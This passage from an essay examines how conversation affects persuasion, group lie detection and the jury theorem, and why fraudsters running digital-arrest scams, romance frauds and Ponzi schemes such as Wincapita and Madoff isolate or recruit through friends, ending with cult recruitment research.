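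The two countries and programmes differed in so many ways that nobody can attribute the contrast to any one difference. Still, people who hear a drama together learn that their neighbours have heard it too, which is a good way to change what seems normal, while people invited to air opinions about the other side learn what their neighbours really think.

### When only some people have heard the message

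In each discussion described so far, either everyone had received a message or nobody had. Outside experiments, people who received a message also talk to people who didn't.

Few Americans watch partisan channels such as Fox News and MSNBC, but these channels can also influence people who don't watch them. Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2017), in *No Need to Watch*, showed partisan programmes to some participants and then had them talk to people who had not watched. The non-viewers' opinions moved as well. This is an example of the two-step flow, and it means that experiments on viewers alone can seriously underestimate a channel's effect on public opinion.

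Conversation can add more to a message's average effect than the message does directly, even if each conversation is less persuasive than the message. Suppose 5 percent of people watch a programme, and it moves each of them by 4 points on a 100-point scale. Averaged over the whole population, that is 0.2 points. Now suppose each viewer talks to three people who didn't watch, no two viewers talk to the same person, and each conversation moves the listener by 2 points. These listeners make up 15 percent of the population, so the conversations add 0.3 points to the average.

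How well this works depends on who is in the group. Druckman and colleagues found that the spread differed between single-party and mixed-party groups. A Republican who hears about a Fox segment from another Republican has little reason to doubt it and may know nothing that counts against it, while a Democrat in the group may have a reason to doubt it and know a counterargument. So a friend the sender hasn't reached protects the target only if she knows something relevant or leans the other way, and otherwise she can be persuaded too.

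A message loses some of its information when people pass it on. In an experiment that the political scientist Taylor Carlson described for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), people read a Reuters article about the American economy in Donald Trump's first months as president and summarized it for someone else. Carlson then gave a nationally representative sample either the article or one of the summaries. People who read a summary learned less than those who read the article, unless the summary's writer was well informed and shared their politics. Reuters is a non-partisan source, but Carlson compares her results with evidence that conversation can amplify partisan bias in the media.

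A message can still persuade after that kind of loss. If the candidate's text gives three reasons to vote for her and the shopkeeper's neighbour hears only that she is good for business, the neighbour may still vote for her. The loss matters more when someone is trying to correct a false story, because a correction usually depends on its details.

### How often is a conversation really mixed?

If mixed discussion cancels a frame, the protection it offers depends on how many conversations are mixed. Suppose everyone in a town has read one of two rival articles, and people talk in random groups of four. If half the town has read each article, seven groups in eight will include readers of both. If only one person in ten has read the second article, about one group in three will include readers of both. Most of those mixed groups will have just one reader of the second article, and only about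 one in twenty of all groups will be evenly split.

The only person in a group who has read a message is in a weak position to persuade the others. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with it about a third of the time. They did so far less often when one other person gave the right answer. A lone reader can still offer an argument the others haven't heard, but social comparison pushes him toward the group's view, and he may decide to keep quiet.

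A sender who far outspends her rival has two advantages. She reaches more people, and most of them talk only to others who have also heard from her. Friends also tend to resemble each other, which makes groups split evenly between the two senders even rarer.

Organisers can put mixed groups together on purpose. In September 2019, 523 Americans spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants got balanced briefings checked by experts from both parties, talked in small moderated groups and questioned panels of experts who disagreed (Bzdek, 2026, *Can deliberation save democracy?*). They also ate with their groups all weekend and had to agree on questions for the experts (Political Science Now, *Partisan polarization is alive and well, but is it insurmountable?*).

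James Fishkin, the political scientist who led the project, and his colleagues reported the results in *Is deliberation an antidote to extreme partisan polarization?*. Compared with a control group, participants moved much closer together on policy, and Democrats and Republicans disliked each other much less. *Deliberative Distortions?*, which covers 21 events like the one in Dallas and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, found no strong or regular tendency for groups to polarise.

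The results from these events and from Colorado can both be right, because the conditions differed. In Colorado, people talked only with others who shared their politics, while Fishkin's groups included opponents and met over a long weekend with a moderator and extensive factual briefings. His control group only answered the surveys, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the talk and how much from the briefings or the experts. Few senders would pay for such a weekend, since it gives their rivals equal time.

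Druckman's experiments are closer to ordinary talk because they are short and have no panel of experts. But his participants were mostly students, who talked with people they might never see again about an article a researcher had just given them to read. His results show that a frame's effect can vanish in conversation, and that this depends on who is in the group, but we can't infer from them how much of a real campaign's effect would vanish. Friends may persuade each other more than strangers do, and they can return to a subject next week, but they can also avoid it. In all the group experiments, somebody decided who would talk and made sure the subject came up. Outside an experiment, a shopkeeper who has known for years that his brother-in-law votes the other way may talk to him only about football.

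## Are groups better than individuals at spotting lies?

Whether a sender is lying has a right answer, so researchers can compare how often people reach it alone and together. Druckman and Nelson could show that talk changed opinions about campaign finance reform, but not that it improved them, because two people who read different articles about the reform can reasonably disagree.

People judging alone are bad at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe others "truth bias".

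### Three people watch a video

Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested whether groups of three spot lies better than individuals. Participants watched ten videos of people making statements and judged each statement true or false, either alone or after a group discussion. Individuals were right 53.6 percent of the time and groups 61.7 percent, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). In a second experiment, with new statements and nearly twice as many people, individuals were right 53.6 percent of the time and groups 60.3 percent.

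Those were small lies with little at stake. For a third experiment, Klein and Epley used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose contestants could lie to each other for prizes of up to £100,000 (Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* describes the set-up). Individuals got 48.7 percent right and groups 53.2 percent. Groups of three judging these high-stakes lies did about as well as individuals judging the milder ones.

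Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that groups in Klein and Epley's first experiment caught 63.9 percent of the lies, compared with 51.2 percent for individuals, and did slightly better on the truths as well. Greater suspicion alone would not explain this result, because it would also have made the groups reject more truths.

For a sender, this means that 49 lies in 100 get past one listener and 36 get past a group of three. That is a real loss, though many senders could live with it. And a group gives one answer, so when it is fooled, everyone in it may act on the lie. If three people judged a lie separately, and their mistakes were independent, all three would fall for it only 12 percent of the time. A swindler who needs three siblings to sign away the family house might therefore prefer to find them all in one room. (Some liars are convincing to everybody, so the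 true figure for separate judgments is probably higher than 12 percent.)

Klein and Epley also checked whether the groups could have done as well by voting without talking. They combined the judgments of three people who had never spoken to one another. These artificial groups were right 54 percent of the time, hardly better than their members. Conversation made the real groups more accurate, and Klein and Epley think this was because people shared things that only one of them had noticed.

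In their fourth experiment, some people discussed a video before giving their own judgment, and others gave their own judgment first. The first judgment influenced the second, and people did better when they discussed the video first. So if a sender gets a target to agree before she calls her sister, the sister can do less to help her.

### What a majority can do without talking

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much a group can gain from voting alone. Suppose that five jurors each have a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of one another. A majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has probability

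10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The ten and the five are the numbers of ways to choose which jurors are right. With 51 such jurors, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority is more accurate than the individual and approaches certainty as the group grows.

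Majority voting can also make a group less accurate than its members. If each of the five jurors has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 32 percent of the time, and adding jurors lowers that figure further.

Klein and Epley's viewers were barely better than chance, so taking a majority vote among three of them would add little accuracy. By Condorcet's formula, if three people judge independently and are each right 53.6 percent of the time, their majority is right 55 percent of the time. It would take a vote of about seventeen independent people to match the accuracy that three reached by talking.

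A successful lie fools most people, and if each of them privately believes it, a show of hands will make them surer. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) came close to testing whether discussion can correct this, using 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students judged statements about politics and general knowledge, half of them true, in groups of five that the researchers reshuffled every round. Some groups voted straight away, while others could first chat by text for up to three minutes. Everyone in a group stood to earn a dollar when its majority was right.

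Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60 percent of students had leaned toward the correct answer before the vote, and as hard if fewer than 40 percent had.

| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat | Individual votes right, chat | Majority right, no chat | Majority right, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

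Chat doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements and reduced it on easy ones. Yet individual students voted a little more accurately after a chat, even on the easy statements.

Burdea and Woon suggest that talk may spread doubt and so push groups towards guessing, but they say this doesn't fit the medium statements well. The jury theorem offers a simpler explanation. If five people vote independently and each is right 77 percent of the time, the majority should be right 92 percent of the time, and the silent groups matched that figure exactly. After a chat, though, the students mostly voted as a block. Between 65 and 70 percent of votes were unanimous, compared with 15 to 20 percent without chat. Five people who always vote together are no more likely to be right than one person, and the groups that chatted were almost exactly as accurate as their individual members. Losing the benefit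 of independent errors outweighed anything the students learned from each other on easy statements, whereas voting independently had been making groups less accurate on hard ones.

The effect of discussion therefore depends on whether the sender needs to persuade a majority or just a number of individuals. A candidate who tells a committee a clumsy lie may do better if its members talk before they vote. A swindler looking for individual victims gains nothing from such talk, since it makes each person slightly more likely to see through the same lie.

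The students also estimated, before and after, how likely each statement was to be true. On hard statements, they initially gave the right answer a 39 percent chance on average. This fell to 36 percent among those who saw only how their group had voted and rose to 43 percent among those who also chatted.

Some conversations contained little, however, because people who already agree on an answer see little reason to explain it. One group's entire discussion of the false statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants had risen since 2007 consisted of four members saying they had answered "true". Students offered facts and arguments in about 20 percent of messages on easy statements, compared with 29 percent on medium ones and 26 percent on hard ones.

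These results suggest that discussion may help most when most people have already fallen for a falsehood. I consider this tentative, as do Burdea and Woon, who call this part of their analysis exploratory.

The hard statements also included true ones that students wrongly disbelieved, so the gain on them doesn't only reflect better detection of falsehoods. Even after chatting, groups got more than half of the hard statements wrong. Results also varied widely between statements. The groups that chatted all worked out that the 1896 Olympics were not held in Rome, but they also all rejected a senator's claim that 90 percent of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales, which fact-checkers had rated true.

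### Does the advantage hold up?

Other experiments on lies have had mixed results. Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004) had students watch ten videotaped people give opinions on the death penalty or on smoking in public. Groups of six were better than individuals at recognising the lies but not the truths, and Klein and Epley later found the same pattern. Group members also became more confident in their ability to judge. That confidence is a risk when a group believes a lie, because its members think they have already checked it.

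Ernest Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *Group and individual accuracy in deception detection*, tested 129 people and found no significant difference in accuracy between groups and individuals. They used only two speakers, though, so the result may reflect those speakers more than how well groups spot lies.

*Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues (2021), is the closest thing to a later test of Klein and Epley's result. They asked 250 people to read 16 short accounts of holidays, half of them invented, and judge which were real. Most participants then read the judgments and reasons of one, five, nine or thirteen earlier readers and answered again. Participants did not talk to one another. A control group instead read a short summary of each story.

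People who saw thirteen opinions improved from 63.6 to 67.9 percent, or about two thirds of a story out of sixteen. People who saw one opinion gained one percentage point. The control group fell from 61.1 to 58.4 percent. The difference between the control group and the people who saw one opinion narrowly missed statistical significance, and most of it came from the control group's decline. The groups that saw more opinions had no matching control group, and the number of opinions made no significant difference.

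This is weak evidence that other people's judgments help, and it doesn't replicate Klein and Epley's finding, which was about discussion. The opinions that participants read were right about 70 percent of the time, so copying one at random would have worked about as well as weighing up to thirteen, as the participants did. The lack of discussion may be part of the reason, since participants couldn't ask the earlier readers what they meant or tell them that they had missed something.

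Hamlin and colleagues also picked stories that about 60 percent of people had judged correctly in a trial run. By the jury theorem, such stories favour groups over individuals, but a sender would pick the stories that most people got wrong.

### False news stories

People judging a video of a stranger have little to argue about beyond how the speaker looks and sounds, but they may know something about the claims in a news story. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) gave 111 Italian students two real news stories and two false ones, which said that Covid vaccines contain formaldehyde and that mammograms raise the risk of thyroid cancer. The students rated the truth of each story on a six-point scale. Later they discussed two of the stories in groups of three, for six minutes per story, and wrote down their reasoning about the other two alone. Then they rated all four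 again.

On a scale where 6 is the most accurate, ratings of the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. After solitary writing they rose from 3.88 to 4.08, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Extra time to think therefore doesn't explain the whole gain from discussion. The before-and-after comparison in Colorado didn't rule out that extra time explained all of the change in attitudes there.

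Students were more likely to improve with more accurate partners than to get worse with less accurate ones. Of the 45 whose partners started out more accurate than they were, 30 improved. Of the 44 whose partners started out less accurate, 16 got worse. In four groups, all three members initially believed the false story, but 5 of those 12 students later rejected it. The majority vote in the jury theorem would have failed in these groups because every initial vote was wrong. Discussion still helped some of the students, perhaps because a person can believe a story and still mention a detail that bothers him.

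The students got no better at recognising the real stories. Their average rating of those stories fell from 3.30 to 3.15, a drop that could be due to chance. Carbone and colleagues point out that a weak argument may be enough to raise doubts about a story, while confirming one takes facts. If so, discussion protects people from lies partly by making them harder to convince of anything, which would also make honest senders less persuasive.

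This is one small study with four news stories, and the difference between discussion and solitary writing only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also made the discussions unusually good by asking for reasons on both sides and having every student speak in turn. Friends discussing the formaldehyde story over dinner may well not do either.

### A liar who can answer back

In all of these experiments, the lie stayed the same while the group discussed it. The speaker on the video couldn't hear that someone had found his story about the weekend odd, or respond with a better one. A real sender often can. A swindler whose target says "my brother thinks this is a scam" can explain away the brother's doubts. He can also try out ten stories and keep the one that survives discussion. None of these experiments tested a persuader who adapts, so their figures measure how well groups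 do against a sender who has made no effort to get past them.

Discussion may work better against such a sender when group members bring in outside facts. Everyone in Klein and Epley's groups had watched the same video, so they could pool their impressions of the speaker, but none of them knew anything else about him.

### How people find out in ordinary life

In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had uncovered and how they did it. Most had relied on information from a third party, physical evidence, a conflict with what they already knew, or a confession, rather than on the liar's face or voice. Masip and Herrero found much the same in 2015 among police officers and other adults.

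A speaker's manner may still play a part earlier on. Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2018), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, argue that a nervous look or an odd pause can make someone suspicious enough to look for evidence. Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, re-examined the data and disputed this, but on either view people establish that something is a lie through evidence.

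Getting information from a third party is the closest equivalent in this research to targets comparing notes. The shopkeeper only needs to meet the cyclist and see her text to catch the lie, even if he is bad at reading the candidate's face. Klein and Epley's modest eight-point advantage therefore probably understates how well targets can detect lies when they hold different pieces of evidence. It may overstate their ability when a sender has told them all the same thing and none of them knows otherwise.

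Groups can also spot a lie without the majority that Condorcet's theorem relies on. One person who knows a fact that exposes the lie is enough, provided that she speaks up and can show the others why she is right. If each person a target talks to has a one in twenty chance of knowing such a fact, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 14 percent among three people and 64 percent among twenty. Carbone and colleagues cite experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which people given reasoning problems recognised a correct answer when a group member proposed it, even if they had started with a different one. A text message that promises the opposite of the one you received is about as easy to check as a proof.

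Recalled lies are a biased sample because the students could describe only the lies they had discovered, and nobody knows how many others they still believe. Park's study shows how discovered lies came out, but it doesn't show that talk usually exposes lies. A husband who lies about an affair has to keep the story going for years, and every year brings more people who might contradict it. A swindler needs far less time, and he may ask the target to tell no one until the money has gone through.

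## Why do some fraudsters isolate victims while others recruit through friends?

Both kinds of fraudster know that people talk, but they differ in what a victim could truthfully tell others. Some ask the victim to tell no one because a phone call to her brother would expose their story. Others want her to tell her brother and will pay her a bonus if he joins.

### Stories that an outsider would spoil

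In India, fraudsters posing as police hold people under what they call "digital arrest", which the police officer Ashish (2026) describes in *Digital arrest*. A caller tells the target that her phone number, her bank account or a parcel in her name has turned up in a serious criminal case. He says there is a warrant for her arrest, so she must stay on a video call and speak to nobody else. Then he asks for money, perhaps as bail or as a deposit while investigators check her accounts. Other callers pose as his superiors, wearing uniforms and showing forged notices.

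Indian law has no "digital arrest" procedure. Anyone who knows this can end the fraud by telling the target, so the fraudster has to keep her from talking to such people. The supposed investigation gives her a reason for secrecy, and the threat of arrest makes it seem dangerous to wait. The constant call leaves her no private moment to phone a relative. Sethi (2026), in *Senior citizen duped of Rs 1.20 crore in ‘digital arrest’ in Uttarakhand*, reports that fraudsters allegedly kept a woman on WhatsApp calls for nearly 12 days. She lost 12 million rupees, well over $100,000.

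Spending twelve days on one victim is a lot of work. A target who speaks to nobody also can't recommend the fraudster, so the fraudster gets no spillover and has to find the next victim himself.

Romance fraud takes months, and nobody can keep a target on the phone that long. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 victims in Iran. The fraudsters often kept victims from meeting the fraudsters' friends or hid their social media accounts, so the victims had nobody to ask about them. This could also raise suspicion, because a partner without friends looks odd. One woman grew suspicious when her boyfriend kept her away from his friends, and another when a screenshot he sent her showed the Instagram app he had said he didn't use.

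Iranian law also helped isolate victims. It forbids romantic relationships before marriage, and some families punish them violently, so many victims were hiding the relationship before any fraudster asked them to. One woman said a neighbour could have beaten her in the street for being seen with a man. Her fraudster knew this and suggested that they either meet at his house or not meet at all, and not meeting seemed normal to her.

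### Does it help to have someone to ask?

The best-known numbers come from *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019). The FINRA Foundation, set up by the American brokerage industry's regulator, worked with the BBB Institute and Stanford's Center on Longevity to survey 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47 percent had refused to engage with the fraudster, 30 percent had engaged but kept their money, and 23 percent had lost some.

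Among people who engaged with the offer, those who discussed it with nobody at the time were more likely to lose money, as were those who had nobody to discuss it with. Victims also reported feeling slightly lonelier than other respondents (4.5 versus 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9).

This fits the idea that a second opinion protects people, but there are other explanations. Someone who is already suspicious has more reason to ask a friend, and might have kept her money anyway. A skilled fraudster may be better both at keeping people silent and at taking their money. DeLiema and colleagues also don't report how much more often the silent group lost money, so the advantage of talking could be large or slight.

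It is also hard to tell in which direction the sample is biased. Fewer than 2% of the people invited to take the survey completed it. A man whose wife laughs at a scam email may never report it, and leaving him out makes talking to others look less useful than it is. The survey may also miss victims who still don't know they were robbed because a friend assured them that the caller sounded genuine, which would make talking look more useful than it is.

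Strangers can step in too. A fifth of those who engaged said that an organisation, such as a bank or a wire transfer service, had tried to stop the scam, and 51 percent of that group kept their money. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but by their own figures about 57 percent of everyone who engaged kept their money, so people who got a warning did slightly worse than average. The warnings may still have helped, because cashiers and bank tellers usually step in when someone is about to pay, and many of the others had probably walked away long before that. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many customers at that same point would have paid without a warning.

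Some fraudsters also coach their targets on how to answer a bank employee's questions, so that even when targets talk to an outsider, they repeat the fraudster's story.

Talk before the scam may do more good than talk during it. Among people who had already heard of the particular scam, 9 percent lost money, compared with 34 percent of the rest. More than 40 percent of respondents said they had learned about scams by word of mouth. A person who heard about digital arrest from a colleague last month brings the outsider's knowledge to the call with her, and the fraudster can't cut her off from it. (Again, people who know about scams may be more careful in other ways.)

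Later research gives more detail about these conversations but no success rates. In several of the Iranian cases, a relative or friend recognized the fraud before the victim did. One woman's sister exposed the fraudster by tracing who owned his SIM card. A psychologist found the real photo, age and job of her client's boyfriend, but the client struggled at first to accept the findings.

Many targets don't accept warnings from relatives. In *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) analysed 405 Reddit posts in which people sought help with scams. Many of the posts about romance fraud came from relatives whose warnings had failed. One wrote that after the poster's sister raised the subject with an aunt, the aunt refused to speak to her for days. Another wrote that an uncle had spent two years giving his life savings to someone posing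 as a celebrity.

Posts like these overstate how often warnings fail, since people whose relatives listen have less reason to ask strangers for advice. But they show why a warning can be harder to accept in one fraud than in another. A woman under "digital arrest" would be relieved to learn that the officer is fake, but a man in love with a scammer would lose his partner if he believed the warning, so he has a reason to reject what his family tells him. The more they press him, the more he may feel that only his partner understands him.

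### When the first victims are happy

A Ponzi scheme is a fake investment that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Its operator doesn't need to keep investors apart, because for a long time they have nothing bad to say about it.

Suppose a fraudster promises to turn €1,000 into €1,500 in six months, and ten people join. Each tells two friends, who join when the first ten are paid. Those friends later recruit two more people each in the same way, and so on. Everyone withdraws their money when it falls due. In the fifth half-year, the town is running out of people who might be interested, and only 40 join.

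| Half-year | New investors | Paid in | Due to earlier investors | Left in the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| 2 | 20 | €20,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| 3 | 40 | €40,000 | €30,000 | €25,000 |
| 4 | 80 | €80,000 | €60,000 | €45,000 |
| 5 | 40 | €40,000 | €120,000 | €35,000 short |

By the end of the second year, 70 people have received their money back on time, plus €500 each. A careful newcomer could question all of them and hear only truthful praise. Then withdrawal requests exceed new deposits by more than the operator has in the account. If he runs off with the €85,000 he holds at that point, 120 people lose everything they put in.

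The newcomer would be wrong to treat the payouts as evidence about the business. Suppose she thinks a real investment and a Ponzi scheme are equally likely. Either would have paid its investors so far, so she should still think them equally likely whether she hears from one investor or seventy. The reports rule out only a thief who would have kept the first €10,000. To distinguish a real investment from a Ponzi scheme, she would need to know where the profits come from, and the investors don't know that.

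The scheme lasts longer if investors leave their profits in. If only a quarter of the 80 people in the last group had asked for their money, the operator would have owed €30,000, which the new deposits would have covered.

### A club you could join only through a friend

Wincapita was a Finnish Ponzi scheme that one man ran through a website from 2003 to 2008. It drew in more than 10,000 people, about one Finn in 500, and claimed to profit from sports betting and later from currency trading. In *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, Rantala (2016) used police records to reconstruct who had recruited whom.

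People could join only if a member who knew them personally invited them. That member received €200 in the club's virtual money for each recruit, plus a fifth of the recruit's profits, so friends who honestly recommended the club also gained from doing so. Nobody could withdraw an investment for six months. In the pairs for which Rantala knew both dates, the typical recruit joined seven months after the person who invited them, and most recruits joined after that person had made a profit.

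Only a quarter of the members recruited anybody, and half of those recruited no more than two people. But one member brought in 120. The most active recruiters tended to have jobs or positions that put them in touch with many people every day, such as sales representative, manager or active member of a religious community. At most 15 steps separated any member from the founder. When Rantala simulated a scheme of the same size, with the same share of recruiters and the same average number of recruits but without the few very active recruiters, it took 161 steps on average to reach everyone. So an operator doesn't need most of his victims to recruit, as long as he wins over a few who know many people.

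Rantala suggests that some investors replaced the question of whether they trusted the scheme with the easier one of whether they trusted the person telling them about it. The published version of the study, *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2019), found that people invested more when their inviter was older, better educated and richer than they were. These are sensible things to look for in a financial adviser, but the inviters knew no more about the club's trading than the people they invited.

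Most members seem to have believed what they told their friends. *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) used administrative data to follow the earnings of people who had joined a Ponzi scheme. Their income from work fell as soon as they joined and again when the scheme collapsed. The researchers think the first fall came from people working less because they believed they were getting rich. Someone who knew it was a fraud would have had less reason to slow down at work.

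Wincapita's operator still feared one kind of talk. The rules forbade members to write about the club on websites and forums or in mass emails, and meetings could not be open to the public. Members could talk to friends, who would mostly hear good news, but not to the world, which contains accountants. (Cults also control whom their members talk to, though for different ends.)

In September 2007, a television journalist suggested that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many members later told the police that the report had strengthened their faith. When the authorities took no visible action, members concluded that the authorities must have investigated Wincapita and found nothing wrong. More than a quarter of the investors in Rantala's data joined in 2008, months after the warning and in about the last two months before the collapse.

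The journalist had a good argument but could not point to a victim, because until the website went down in March 2008, no member could say that she had asked for her money and not received it. Talking to one another protects people when one of them has lost money or knows a fact that contradicts the story. When everyone's experience so far has been good, it brings in new victims, especially among people who trust each other.

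Whether fraudsters isolate their victims depends less on skill than on whether the people around the victim know enough to stop the fraud in time. The fake policeman isolates his target because her brother already knows enough to stop him, while the Ponzi operator can let her talk to her brother because nobody in the family will know enough until it is too late.

The Wincapita case shows that honest word of mouth can spread a fraud to thousands of people, but Rantala's data can't show how often talk stops one. The police recorded the people who joined and not those who declined, so nobody knows whether members persuaded most of their friends or one in fifty. The data also leave out small schemes that ended because the founder's first ten friends all said no, since those don't produce a police record like Wincapita's 53,000 pages. Schemes that haven't collapsed yet are missing too, because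 they still look like good investments.

### Why victims keep quiet

Once a fraud has failed, its victims hold exactly the evidence that the next target needs. Many never pass it on.

*On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) describes how confidence tricksters dealt with this risk. They offered the victim, or "mark", a bet they said was fixed in his favour, let him win a little, then took everything in a supposed accident. Most marks went home quietly. If one seemed likely to complain, a gang member stayed behind to console him and help him accept the loss. Tricksters called this "cooling the mark out", and did it because an angry mark might go to the police or scare off future victims.

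Goffman thought that the money explained only part of the mark's anger. The mark had committed himself to believing he was shrewd when he took the bet, and now he had proof that he wasn't. The consoler gave him a way to think about the loss that he could live with. Goffman offered no figures, but his account suggests why consoling works. A victim who complains has to admit that he was fooled and, in this trick, that he thought he was cheating somebody else.

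Modern victims have good reason to expect little sympathy. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 43 percent of people who had refused to engage with a scam considered fraud victims gullible, as did 36 percent of those who had lost money themselves. In an earlier FINRA Foundation study that they cite, 47 percent of victims blamed themselves. Chanenson and colleagues quote a poster who fell for a fake debt collector despite having studied cybersecurity, and who found it very hard that even close friends were dismissive.

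Suppose a swindler has robbed one person in five in a town where everyone has ten friends. As with the candidate's texts, the chance that a given person has at least one victim among her friends is about 89 percent. But if shame keeps nine in ten victims from telling anybody, the chance that she hears of the fraud from one of them is only 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

Some fraudsters deliberately give their victims a reason to feel ashamed. Rediff's *How Cyber Crooks Used 'Digital Arrest' To Swindle Rs 28.51 Lakh* (2026) describes a gang that allegedly threatened a 66-year-old retired telecoms employee with false money-laundering charges and public humiliation. Others choose targets who already have something to hide. Chanenson and colleagues describe fraudsters who pose as a drug cartel and demand money from people who have recently contacted a sex worker. These victims hesitate to go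 to the police because they would have to explain how the extortion started.

Changing what the victim has to confess can help. One of the Iranian women Amirkhani and colleagues interviewed told her dormitory friends, who encouraged her to leave the man and see a lawyer. She reported the case as financial fraud and recovered her money. She didn't mention a romance, which could have got her into legal trouble.

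Members of a Ponzi scheme who recruited others have more to be ashamed of, because they have to face friends who lost money on their advice. Finnish police files record broken friendships, divorces and suicides after the Wincapita scheme collapsed. Some members refused to accept that it had been a fraud, whatever evidence the police showed them. Even members who made money had reason to regret joining, because Finnish law takes away the profits of a crime even from people who acted in good faith, and the authorities froze assets equal to their gains.

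### When everyone hears about the losses

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme worth billions of dollars that collapsed in December 2008. Many of his victims were Jewish people and charities. Such community fraud is common among the schemes that regulators catch. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) cites a study of 367 Ponzi schemes in which a shared religion was one of the most frequent links between fraudster and victims. About half of Madoff's clients are thought to have lost no money, presumably because they had already withdrawn as much as they put in. They could have recommended him in good faith for years.

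Gurun and colleagues used a court's list of Madoff's victims to see what people nearby did with their savings. In areas with more victims, investors withdrew more money from investment advisers unconnected to Madoff, and local banks received more deposits. They estimated that the scandal caused about $363 billion in withdrawals. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5 percent of that, so most of it probably came from people who had lost nothing.

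The withdrawals were concentrated in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population, and the effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles. Both patterns suggest that the alarm spread more through people who knew one another than through the national news, although local newspapers could have produced similar patterns. The 2008 financial crisis could also have caused withdrawals in the same places, because Florida, for example, had many victims and a terrible housing market. Gurun and colleagues addressed this in several ways, including by comparing advisers in the same county whose clients lived in different states, and the result held up.

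People who had heard about real losses thus became much harder to persuade, and up to four years later there was no sign that they had put the money back. But their caution hurt honest advisers. Firms with clients in the affected regions were over 40 percent more likely to close than other firms. Firms that also helped clients with financial planning lost far less business, probably because their clients knew and trusted them. Many of Madoff's clients had trusted him too, because he seemed to be one of them.

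## How do cults keep members convinced, and what breaks the hold?

Madoff's clients trusted him with their savings. A cult leader asks for more, often a follower's job, home and old friends as well, and needs the trust to last for years. Followers who live and work together also have all day to compare notes. ("Cult" is a disputed word, and many sociologists prefer "new religious movement". Here it means a group whose leaders claim control over most of a member's life.)

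In the 1970s, many American parents concluded that cults had brainwashed their children. Some hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped the young people and held them until they renounced the group. If the parents were right, these groups could persuade almost anybody, and it would hardly matter what members said to one another.

### Most visitors go home

Personal ties seem to help religious groups win converts. In 1980 the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published figures from Mormon missionaries, whose church is large, established and keeps good records. About one in a thousand calls at strangers' doors led to a conversion. Among people who first met missionaries in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half converted. Personal ties probably don't explain the whole gap, since people who agree to such a meeting may already be somewhat interested.

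*Networks and Religion* (2014) discusses Stark and Bainbridge's conclusion that ordinary members do most of the recruiting by making close friends outside the church. Written advice to Mormons told them to play down religion until a friendship had formed.

Stark had seen something similar in a cult. In the early 1960s he and John Lofland followed the first American converts of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. Many were already friends, neighbours or relatives, and the group stopped growing for a time after it moved to San Francisco, where its members knew nobody. Lofland and Stark used what they saw to draw up a list of steps towards conversion. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) checked the list against ten case studies and found that several steps applied only to some kinds of group. Greil and Rudy singled out two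 steps from the list, forming emotional bonds with members and spending a lot of time with them.

By the late 1970s many people suspected Moon's followers, known as "Moonies", of brainwashing. The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested this for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker (2011) recalls that she waited about two years until she could study the movement on her own terms, with independent funding and a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. She also lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time.

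The usual way in was a weekend workshop. Hosts never left guests alone and praised them generously. According to The Spectator (1984), someone in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose. About a thousand people attended a workshop in 1979. The Spectator reports that 10 percent of workshop guests joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Other summaries of Barker's book disagree about the first figure but put the second close to 4 percent.

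The workshops were easy to resist. Only 4 percent of weekend guests became full-time members. Of everyone who visited a Moonie centre at least once, fewer than one in 200 was still in the movement two years later, according to a comment reproduced in Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie*. Critics of the movement found the 4 percent impressive because only about 1 percent of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward when he invited them to, and they then went back to their families and jobs. But Graham's figure is a share of a stadium crowd, whereas workshop guests had already met members and agreed to give up a weekend.

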